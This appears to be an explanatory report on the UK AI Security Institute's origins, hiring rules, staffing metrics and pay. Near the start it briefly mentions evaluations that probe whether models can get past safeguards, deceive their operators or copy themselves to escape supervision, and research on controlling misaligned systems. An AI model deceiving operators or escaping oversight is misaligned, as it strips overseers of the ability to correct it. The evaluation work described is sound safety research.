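# How the UK AI Security Institute recruits AI safety researchers, and its effect on London and Whitehall

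## The Taskforce, the institute and the civil service they recruit into

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, study ways of making those models safer and advise ministers on the risks. It grew out of the Taskforce, a small team the government set up in 2023. By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 researchers and engineers, most of whom work in London, as well as policy and operations staff.

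They work on AI safety, which is technical and social research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether from misuse, accidents or people losing control of a system. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) want the same researchers and can pay them far more than a ministry normally can. A government that hopes to employ them has to work out why they would come and whether its own rules allow it to hire them.

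### What the institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

Here, an evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations measure whether a model could help a person mount a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon. In others, testers try to get past the model's safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to find out whether a determined user could. Others test for abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The founding paper also listed effects on society, including manipulation and bias.

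The government wanted its own testers for two reasons. Most evaluations of the leading models were taking place inside the companies that built them, so outsiders could not verify the results. And tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge, which only a state holds. The second reason considerably reduces the number of possible recruits, because the people who run such tests must understand the models and also be able to get a security clearance.

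Institute staff research alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) and control (overseeing a system safely even when its aims are somewhat wrong). They also study how AI might influence people's opinions, and they publish software, such as the evaluation tool Inspect, that outside researchers can use for their own tests.

The institute's advice to ministers can reach the Prime Minister. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute had warned him that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise it, though its staff said they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times reported the exchange in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

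The institute is not a regulator and cannot block the release of a model, nor does it certify any model as safe. Companies show it their unreleased models voluntarily; no law compels them to (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The arrangement came under strain in the autumn of 2026. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).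 Because the institute cannot demand access to models, it has to give developers a reason to cooperate. Much of what it can offer them is competent testing, which depends on whom it can hire.

Until the summer of 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff were civil servants, and it lacked the separate legal footing of a university institute or a public agency. Burnham broke up DSIT when he took office in July 2026, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) stated that the institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall (the ministries and officials of central government). By November the institute described itself as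 part of the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Taskforce, to direct the government's overall AI strategy. Most of the institute's hiring took place under DSIT and its rules.

### From Taskforce to institute

The government first announced a taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy, and funded it on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after AI systems that learn from huge volumes of data and can then perform many different tasks. Much of the plan was about adopting AI, though it also covered safety. The £100 million was for foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, and was separate from some £900 million for computing. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, and spoke at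 length about productivity and "sovereign" national capability. A researcher mainly worried about catastrophic risk would probably not have seen a job there.

By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. On 18 June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, became the Taskforce's chair, reporting directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit that Britain would host that autumn. AI companies had by then promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and said that Hogarth's team would have the same agility and delegated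 authority.

On 7 September 2023 the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report attributed the new name to the risks that the most advanced systems might bring (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). On 2 November, as the AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the Taskforce as the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

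The Taskforce's researchers and their evaluations moved into the institute. The other two parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. In a little over six months, a programme largely about adopting AI had produced a standing organisation for safety research. This mattered to recruits in practice because the government now spoke of funding the work for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could keep showing that it needed the money.

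On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, gave the body its present name, the AI Security Institute, which kept the same initials. He also tied it more closely to national security and crime. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work would not change.

### How a British department hires and pays

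Hogarth called the Frontier AI Taskforce a start-up inside government. But the Taskforce said at the end of its progress report that it followed the same rules as the rest of government, which were not written with AI researchers in mind.

Since 2010 an Act of Parliament has required departments to fill civil service posts on merit, after fair and open competition. A manager writes a job description and settles the grade, and the department advertises the post. A panel then sifts the applications, interviews the shortlisted candidates against published criteria and offers the job to whoever scores highest. Candidates often have to shape their answers to a formula called STAR (situation, task, action, result), which comes more naturally to existing civil servants than to outsiders. The system exists to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to people they know. It is awkward for recruiting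 in a field where most of the serious candidates know one another, because a manager who has found the right person still cannot simply make an offer. The Civil Service Commission, the independent body that enforces the rule, can permit exceptions, and the institute came to rely on them.

Civil service pay depends on the grade of the post. The grades run from administrative staff through Grade 7 and Grade 6, which include experienced advisers and team leaders, to the Senior Civil Service. Each grade has a pay band, and newcomers usually start near the bottom of it. A specialist who wants much more money has to be promoted, which tends to mean more management and less research. The Treasury, the finance ministry, limits how much departments may raise pay each year, and its ministers must approve salaries above a set threshold. The Taskforce was not exempt from Treasury spending controls, and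 DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its spending as accounting officer.

The civil service can counter this with a good pension. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of an employee's base salary on top of their pay. That calculation excludes the allowance that lifts technical staff's pay well above the ordinary bands. A pension is also a weak incentive for a researcher in her twenties who plans to stay for two years.

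Some institute posts need no security clearance. Others may require one of the two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most secret material, usually requires ten or more. A researcher who moves from California to join the institute may therefore have to wait years before she can work on its most sensitive projects. The civil service in general also restricts hiring by nationality. The institute's policy and operations staff must have Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or some other qualifying status, but it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas.

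The last set of rules concerns conflicts of interest. People with a stake in the industry may have to give it up when they join. Hogarth, for example, agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Under the business appointment rules, for up to two years after leaving, a former official may need the old department's permission to take an outside job, and the department can attach conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Most civil servants rarely need to think about this, but a safety researcher's obvious next employer may well be a company whose models she has just been testing, which is the sort of move the rules were meant to catch.

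### Who employed safety researchers around London in mid-2023

The Taskforce had a small local pool of researchers to recruit from. The largest employer was Google DeepMind in London, which had its own teams for alignment and other safety work. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied risks from advanced AI since the 2000s and would close in 2024, and the machine learning group led by Yarin Gal, who became the Taskforce's research director while keeping his university post. At Cambridge, David Krueger led a group on deep learning and alignment, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worked on wider policy questions. The much younger organisations included the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit that had started within Oxford; Apollo Research, which had announced itself only that May and planned to test models for deception; and Conjecture, a London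 start-up founded the year before. OpenAI was about to announce a London office. When Hogarth arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants. Nearly all the partners that the Taskforce announced in September were American organisations, which suggests that local expertise was scarce, at least in testing frontier models.

In a pool of this size, it matters a great deal where each recruit came from. If a researcher leaves Google DeepMind for the institute, Whitehall gains an expert, but London has the same number of safety researchers as before, and the team she left may be worse off. She is a moved hire, as is anyone who comes from another safety employer in London, Oxford or Cambridge. An additional hire is someone who would not have done safety research in London without the institute, such as a researcher who emigrates from Berkeley to join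 it or a security engineer who had never worked on AI safety. The vetting rules are hardest on recruits from abroad, even though they are among the clearest additions the institute could make.

Real hires are harder than invented ones to classify as additions to the pool of researchers or moves within it. A career history shows a person's last employer, but not what she would have done had the institute not existed. A new Cambridge PhD who joins the institute looks like an addition, but she might otherwise have gone to DeepMind a month later. Conversely, if the institute hires someone from DeepMind, DeepMind may fill the vacancy with someone from abroad, which would enlarge the pool indirectly.

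Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Their judgement is about Whitehall, where a department that began with a single specialist was almost certain to gain from hiring more. It doesn't settle whether the state added to London's pool of safety researchers or moved people around within it.

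## The first year of hiring, June 2023 to May 2024

Hogarth found only one specialist at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a PhD student of David Krueger's. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, had recruited him as an AI policy adviser, and he paused his doctorate to start in April 2023. By Hogarth's count, he had three years of experience in frontier AI. "We need more Nitarshans!" Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report.

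Hogarth published four of these reports, in September and October 2023 and in February and May 2024, and they are the main record of who joined. He also used each one to invite researchers to apply, so he had good reason to make the team sound impressive. The names and dates are reliable enough, but his totals need to be read with more caution.

### The public call

On 18 June 2023, the day the government announced his appointment, Hogarth asked AI specialists and safety researchers on Twitter to get in touch. He said he had £100 million to spend on AI safety and an international conference to prepare for, and he linked to an online form. The form was for people who had tested large language models, trained or fine-tuned them, or done technical research on how they affect society, and it had space for other suggestions.

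Someone with no connection to the Taskforce copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious problems. The call therefore reached a sympathetic audience without the Taskforce having to look for one.

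Formal vacancies followed in the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two, both advertised on LinkedIn. The senior research engineer needed excellent knowledge of training, adapting or evaluating the latest models. The Taskforce also wanted this person to care deeply about the "societal impacts and long-term implications of their work", a description that would have suited safety researchers better than most engineers. The senior software engineer needed substantial experience of building systems, and would make tools for the team where nothing on the market was good enough.

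### Who joined

Yarin Gal was the first senior recruit. According to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, he became research director in September 2023 but remained an associate professor at Oxford, where he was also a college tutor in computer science. Neither the college nor the Taskforce said how he would divide his time between the two jobs.

David Krueger, the Cambridge academic who supervised Rajkumar, took on a smaller role. The government told MPs in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that he would work with the Taskforce while it planned its research before the November summit.

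Hogarth did not name the other researchers who had arrived by September. He wrote only that the team had experience from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and from the Californian AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. These were places where people had worked at some point, not necessarily their most recent employers.

Much of the expertise in that first report belonged to people who had not joined the Taskforce's staff. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, advised Hogarth as a member of the advisory board. So did Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, was to lead joint work on cybersecurity from Trail of Bits, a consultancy that had partnered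 with the Taskforce.

The second report, on 30 October, named two more recruits. One was Jade Leung, who left OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She became the institute's chief technology officer later, and Hogarth first announced that title in AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), although TIME's *Jade Leung* says she left OpenAI to take that job.

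Rumman Chowdhury's position was vaguer. The Frontier AI Taskforce listed her among its recruits, but described her as "working with" the team on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society, and still called her the chief executive of her own organisation, Humane Intelligence. She had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and, in summer 2023, had helped run a very large public test of chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference.

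Hogarth (2024) announced two more research directors on 5 February in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. Geoffrey Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and, before that, a safety team at OpenAI. His best-known idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can supervise systems more capable than she is. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, came to lead the work on societal impacts. Hogarth introduced him as an Oxford professor and did not mention him leaving that post.

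Of the six senior researchers Hogarth announced by name in these months, only Leung and Irving, both from leading AI companies, clearly gave up a job elsewhere. Chowdhury continued to run the organisation she headed, and the other three were academics who kept ties to their universities.

### Secondments, contracts and two early exits

The progress reports contain almost nothing about contracts, except that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment (a temporary loan from an employer) to develop tests of how models affect society. The Taskforce also mentioned the rules that would apply to its appointees "when their term comes to an end", which suggests that at least some of the appointments were fixed-term.

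The nearest official figures on how recruits entered the civil service come from just after the first year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Appointments by exception between 19 August and 4 July 2024* (2024) lists 14 civil servants the department appointed in under seven weeks without the usual open competition. Five of them were technical staff at the institute, one at Grade 7 and four at the grade below. Some of the 2023 recruits may well have been appointed the same way, but the list covers only the summer of 2024.

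The institute also used contractors. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £293,151 contract for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice, running from 1 February to 25 April 2024. The government awarded it directly, without a competitive tender. Such contractors add to what a team can do but may not appear in its staff count.

When Hogarth published his first report, the Bletchley summit was eight weeks away, and the team needed something to show there. Professors could start sooner than full-time recruits from companies because they didn't have to resign from their jobs first. The drawback is that people on loan tend to return to their original employers.

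Krueger and Chowdhury had both left by February 2024. Hogarth thanked Krueger for six months of help setting up the organisation and wrote that Krueger was returning to academia and AI safety advocacy. Krueger's departure was predictable, since the September announcements had tied his role to preparations for the summit.

Chowdhury's departure is harder to interpret. It came 14 weeks after the Taskforce had announced her arrival. According to Hogarth, the institute had agreed with her to find "other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects, and he gave no other reason. He also said the Taskforce had announced her in October as a research director, a title that does not appear in the October report. This may just be loose drafting, or she and the Taskforce may have planned a larger job than the one she ended up doing. Her exit affected the balance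 of the team more than Krueger's did, because she was the most prominent recruit who worked mainly on the social harm that existing systems cause. Summerfield, whose background was in the study of the human mind, took charge of that area.

### What the Taskforce offered in place of lab pay

The second report described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest challenge the team had faced. Pay was the obvious obstacle. Leung took a large pay cut, and TIME's article *Ian Hogarth* noted that the best machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year. The Frontier AI Taskforce added that people also joined the leading companies for the prestige and for what they could learn there, advantages that higher government salaries would not have matched.

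"We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The mission was to judge the companies' models from outside, on the public's behalf. Leung gave this as her reason for joining, telling TIME that decisions about how AI is governed should belong to a body that represents the public and must be made outside the companies that develop the models.

Irving's reasoning was a little different. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* reported that his years inside the labs had convinced him that even companies wanting to put safety ahead of commercial pressure were badly placed to do so. He therefore decided to work on coordination between them. In *Why I joined AISI*, he made the same case to other technical people, arguing that coordination was important and short of resources. The institute published the essay on its website to encourage applications. It is good evidence of Irving's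 motives but weaker evidence of other people's, and researchers who considered the offer but stayed at DeepMind have published no essays explaining why.

Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, gave a similar account to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He admitted that the department had at times worried about whether it could attract the right people. He said it had been "pleasantly surprised" by their quality, which he attributed to a belief within the industry that it should not be checking its own work. He was defending his own department's programme, but his admission of earlier doubts makes the rest of his account more believable.

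The Taskforce also offered researchers resources for their work, some of which were only promised. In September 2023 it wrote that the leading companies had already committed to "deep model access", so that its researchers would face no constraint in testing models. Two months later Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, told the same committee that the agreements with the three leading labs were still under negotiation. The institute had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it could run its planned tests without them. For the time being, its researchers had the kind of access the public would have. Clifford accepted that the companies' wider promise at Bletchley, to let governments test models before release, was not binding and that they could in theory withdraw from it.

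By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, as promised, and in May Hogarth confirmed that it had tested a frontier model ahead of deployment. It could therefore offer researchers unusual access. Academics could normally test a model only after its public release, and company researchers mostly saw their own employer's models. But researchers who joined in September 2023 expecting unrestricted access to the labs' systems may have been frustrated that autumn.

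For computing power, the team first relied on help from the data science unit at No 10. In October the Taskforce told potential recruits that the team would be able to run larger safety experiments on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. The University of Bristol would host it, but it was not yet built. The government did not need to match the labs' computing power, because a team can test models without paying to train them. Hogarth told TIME that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which Britain could not hope to copy, but that safety research needed far less capital.

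No company could offer researchers a comparable link to the Prime Minister's office. Hogarth had a direct line to Sunak, and Ollie Ilott, who became the Taskforce's director and led its civil servants, had previously run the domestic affairs side of Sunak's private office. The head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board alongside the deputy national security adviser. A researcher who found something alarming in a model could expect it to reach people with the power to act. The institute still uses this access to recruit, promising "direct lines to No. 10" in *Expression of Interest*, a recent advert for its red team.

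The chance to work with senior recruits became part of the institute's offer to later candidates. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, one candidate told them that they might get some good people but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth told that story in the report announcing Irving's appointment, then asked readers who would love to work with "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin" to apply. This presumably worked best on junior researchers, who learn from the people around them. The chance to work with such colleagues also answers the objection about prestige and learning more directly than an appeal to public service does.

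### Counting the team in years

The Taskforce measured its success in an unusual way, by its researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience rather than by their number. Hogarth later called this total the institute's "core KPI", or main performance indicator. The total began at 3 years in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only researcher counted. It passed 50 after 11 weeks, stood at 150 on 30 October and reached 168 by January 2024.

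The Taskforce had 14 researchers, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The answer is undated but seems to be from October 2023. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and over 30 in May.

| Date | Total years of experience | Researchers | Years per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | no figure | – |
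| October 2023 | 150 | 14 | 10.7 |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 | 7.3 |
| May 2024 | no figure | over 30 | – |

The October average is suspiciously high. A researcher with 10.7 years of experience by then would have started in early 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Hardly anyone can have worked that long on what the government meant by frontier AI. Hogarth either counted earlier work in machine learning generally, included people in his total whom the minister left out of the 14, such as secondees and part-timers, or did both. None of the four reports defines a year of frontier experience.

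In February 2024 Hogarth said Irving had 8 years of experience in machine learning, while Irving, writing the same year, put it at 10. If the figure for each of the 23 researchers were uncertain by two years, the institute's total could change by 46 years, more than two and a half times the growth it reported between November and January.

Between the autumn and February, the headcount rose by nine and total experience by 18 years, which looks like two years for each extra researcher. This may mean that the institute had turned to hiring junior people, but departures also pull the total down. For illustration, if Krueger and Chowdhury had each counted for ten years and both had been among the original 14, the team without them would have had 12 people and 130 years. To reach 23 people and 168 years, it would then have needed 11 newcomers with 38 years between them, or about three and a half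 years each. The published total would be the same with or without these departures, but with them the institute would have lost two experienced people and had more newcomers to train.

Adding up years of experience also makes a team with a few long careers look stronger than it is. Four professors with 15 years each contribute 60 years, as much as twenty engineers with three years each. The professors may well have better ideas about what to test, but a testing programme also needs people to write the code, run the models and check thousands of answers. Hogarth also did not mention adjusting for part-time work, so the total may include all of Gal's years even though he was still teaching at Oxford.

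The measure is also a poor guide to whether the institute added to Britain's supply of safety researchers. A security engineer who had never worked on AI would add nothing to the total when she joined, even though she might have skills the field lacked, while someone who moved from Google DeepMind in London after eight years there would add eight. The total is a defensible guide to how much Whitehall knew, but using it as a target would encourage managers to hire people who were already in the field.

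Counting the team's combined years of experience was reasonable in the summer of 2023, when the government employed almost nobody who understood the subject and a few experienced people made a large difference. The measure also allowed some generous wording. On 30 October the Taskforce announced that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team. The total had risen from 50 years to 150, so "capacity" evidently meant years of experience. In September Hogarth had promised to scale up the team by another order of magnitude. If he also meant years of experience, the target was about 500, and the total never came near that in the period he reported on.

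The fourth report, in May 2024, gave no figure for experience. By then Hogarth was reporting headcount instead, which is easier to check. In February he had written that the institute had "onboarded" 23 researchers, though that might include some who had since left, and had set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The number rose from 23 to just over 30 in three and a half months, or by about two a month. Reaching even 50 would take nearly three more a month for the rest of 2024.

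Hogarth announced in the same report that the AI Safety Institute would open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. The institute presented this as a way to hire on both sides of the Atlantic. The office was also sensible because many of the people it wanted lived in California and might not want to move. Anyone hired there would add to the British government's expertise without adding to London's.

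### The charge that the network was too narrow

Some critics thought the Taskforce was hiring from a small circle with a particular view of what was dangerous about AI. The Citizens, a campaigning journalism nonprofit, argued in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) that the people in charge of British AI policy were too close to large technology companies. It wanted urgent action on biased algorithms, monopolies and disinformation, and complained that the plans for the summit barely covered them.

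Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported the group's findings about individuals' money and friendships on 30 October, the day of the second progress report. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had taken investment from two founders of DeepMind. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received millions of dollars from Google. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had earlier advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Open Philanthropy's support for him included a $1 million grant for his research on AI risk. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and how its rules on conflicts of interest worked in practice, but got no reply.

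This is weaker evidence about hiring than it looks. Clifford, Bengio and Christiano sat on the advisory board and tested no models. Krueger was the only one of the four who worked there as a researcher, in a limited role that ended within months. Open Philanthropy funding was also very common among people who studied catastrophic risks from AI, since few others funded the work. A government that wanted such specialists in 2023 could hardly have avoided its grantees.

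The Taskforce's own list of former employers supports the critics better. Three of the five organisations on it existed largely or wholly to make advanced AI safe. In June 2023 Clifford had encouraged the audience at an effective altruism conference in London to consider joining the government or taking a secondment there. In his second report Hogarth thanked researchers around San Francisco who had been telling their networks to join. The Taskforce had very little time, and personal recommendation is a quick way to find good people in a small field. But it also tends to bring in people who agree about which problems matter, and these recruits would be choosing which risks the British state tested for.

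The government rejected the charge. In September a spokesperson had disputed that effective altruism influenced its AI policy. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that press coverage had "massively oversold" the division between people concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential ones, and he pointed to the civil society groups that had attended the summit. Clifford added that the institute had given a presentation there on bias and social harm. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to a user whose questions hinted that he was working class. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Paul Scully, a junior minister, answered a related question about advice to the department as a whole. He told Parliament that DSIT would set up a wider group of expert advisers to bring in more varied views, now that the terms of its AI Council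 had ended.

These replies cover what the government worked on and whom it consulted, but not really whom it hired. The government's best evidence on hiring was its recruitment of Chowdhury, Siddarth and Huang, who all worked on AI's effects on society, but Siddarth and Huang were on loan and Chowdhury soon left. Summerfield's appointment was a substantive step because it gave the subject its own research director. The wider complaint has continued since the Taskforce ended. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later argued that worries about existential risk dominated discussion in 2023 and often drew attention away from the harm that companies' control of AI was already doing.

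The narrow network also affected what London gained, because a call that spreads mainly among safety researchers will mostly reach people who already do safety research somewhere. Gal, Krueger and Summerfield already worked in Oxford or Cambridge, and Irving came from a company headquartered in London. But some of these researchers were working in California, and Mian told MPs in November 2023 that people from outside Britain were interested in coming to work at the institute.

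## Pay and hiring outside the usual civil service terms

By April 2024, six months after Hogarth wrote that his team could not compete with AI companies on pay, the AI Safety Institute was advertising technical posts at up to £135,000 a year. That was low compared with what AI companies paid, but very high for Whitehall. The UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024) gives £117,800 as the top of the pay range at the time for a deputy director, the most junior rank in the Senior Civil Service. The institute had to structure its salaries in an unusual way, and it needed permission to hire people quickly at those salaries.

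### The two parts of a technical salary

Technical staff receive a base salary close to ordinary civil service pay, plus a technical talent allowance. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, tells applicants that the allowance is paid with the rest of their salary and that they can spend it as they like, presumably because they might take "allowance" to mean money for expenses.

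The civil service has a pay framework for digital, data and technology specialists, known as DDaT. The institute keeps its technical posts outside that framework, on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an advert open in November 2026, listed the salaries below. The last column adds the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary.

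| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,834 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 | £14,062 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 | £18,299 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 | £22,155 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 | £22,155 |

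An engineer who joins at the bottom of Level 5 earns £105,000 before tax, made up of a £63,165 base salary and a £41,835 allowance. The institute also pays £18,299 towards her pension, bringing the total to £123,299, excluding employer's taxes. If it also contributed on the allowance, the pension payment would be £30,419, so the split saves the government about £12,100 a year on this employee.

The £18,299 is the employer's contribution to the main civil service scheme, which pays a pension worked out by a formula rather than from an account in the recruit's name. For a recruit comparing this with a company pension, the more useful figure is the pension she would eventually receive, which grows with her base salary and not with her full pay.

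The institute has not always made clear that it calculates pension contributions on base salary alone. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert from April 2026, listed a pension contribution of £24,624 next to a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full amount. On the advert's base of £42,495, the contribution would be £12,311, about half as much. The larger figure was probably a mistake in a standard form, because the careers page and the institute's August 2026 adverts both specify the base. An older post, described by the technology news site The Stack, also suggests that contributions are calculated on the base. It had a base of £54,710 and a pension contribution of over £14,000. The employer's average rate at the time was 27%, which gives £14,772 on the base alone.

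### Rising bases, unchanged totals

Total pay has barely changed since the spring of 2024, when the institute offered £105,000 to £135,000 for Levels 5 and 6. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) gave a range of £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6, the same as in November 2026. By May 2025, Jobg8's *Research Scientist* also listed a Level 7 at £145,000. These figures start in 2024, so they don't show what the Taskforce paid its first recruits in 2023.

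The Level 5 base rose 13%, from £55,805 in the summer of 2024 to £63,165 in November 2026. The total did not change, so the allowance fell by the same amount. Between August and November 2026 alone, the base at every level rose by about 2.5%, which looks like an annual civil service pay award, and the institute cut each allowance by as much as the base had risen.

A newcomer at Level 5 in late 2026 therefore earned no more in cash than one who had joined in 2024, although the pension was better. Prices had risen in the meantime, so the offer was worth less, and rival employers had been raising their pay. The institute seemed to know that it had a problem. In July 2026 it was looking for someone to lead its work on pay and retention, and its advert for the post, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, described a labour market "very different from most of the Civil Service".

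### How the pay compares

The institute lists the grade of its technical posts as "Other", so any match with ordinary civil service grades is approximate. Level 5 base pay is closest to Grade 7. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a Grade 7 post in one of DSIT's AI units, *Delivery Manager*, at £58,040 to £64,995 in London and told newcomers to expect the minimum. An engineer starting at Level 5 earns 81% more than a delivery manager starting at Grade 7. Including employer pension contributions reduces the gap to 65%. The two adverts are seven months apart, and a Grade 7 pay award in between would reduce the gap a little further.

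The comparison is more awkward for Whitehall at senior grades. From April 2025, deputy directors earned between £81,000 and £130,000, according to the UK government's *SCS pay 2025 Practitioner Guide* (2025). A Level 4 engineer, one step above the institute's lowest technical level, could earn more than a new deputy director, and a Level 7 researcher earned more than the top of the deputy director range. Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reported that the department was offering £174,000 for an official to run its work on AI and other new technology, only £29,000 more than Level 7 pay.

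The allowance also creates a pay divide among the institute's own staff. Its pay and reward lead, whose job is to work out how to retain researchers, was to earn £44,620, more than a Level 3 engineer's base salary but about £20,000 less than that engineer earns with the allowance. A Level 7 researcher earns more than three times as much as the lead. Policy and operations staff get no allowance because other departments employ many people who can do policy work but very few who can test a frontier model. They may reasonably question this, since ministers can make little use of a test result unless someone can explain it.

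Most junior academics in London would probably also get a pay rise by joining, but researchers at the leading AI companies would often take a pay cut. TIME reported that the best machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year. Even £145,000 is less than a tenth of that, though an ordinary engineer in a London lab also earns much less than those researchers. The Frontier AI Taskforce noted in October 2023 that pay in the field had "ballooned" in recent years, and the institute's totals have not changed since.

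Hogarth's remark therefore still holds, and so does the description of the institute's salaries as unusual. Even with the allowance, the institute cannot outbid Google DeepMind, but people who want to do the work for other reasons can afford to accept. A software engineer with a London mortgage might have to turn the job down at ordinary Grade 7 pay, however much she cared about AI safety, but might be able to take it at £105,000. A recruiter quoted by The Stack thought the institute could realistically attract people from the private sector, because more and more candidates wanted to use their skills to help others.

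The pay scale therefore appeals most to people who are not already well paid for AI research, such as academics, nonprofit staff and engineers from other industries. This helps the institute add to London's supply of safety researchers. A security specialist earning £90,000 at a bank could join the institute and start working on AI without a pay cut, whereas a senior researcher at a frontier lab in London would have to take a large one.

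The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) listed normal pay for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000, but allowed for the possibility of higher pay in that post, which involved running one of three technical teams or building a new one. A secondment can also get around the limit, because the person's usual employer may keep paying her salary. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) described an unnamed department that needed a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. The department couldn't match industry salaries, so it took one on secondment. The institute's adverts also allow secondments, though an engineer on loan from a company whose models she was testing would have a conflict of interest.

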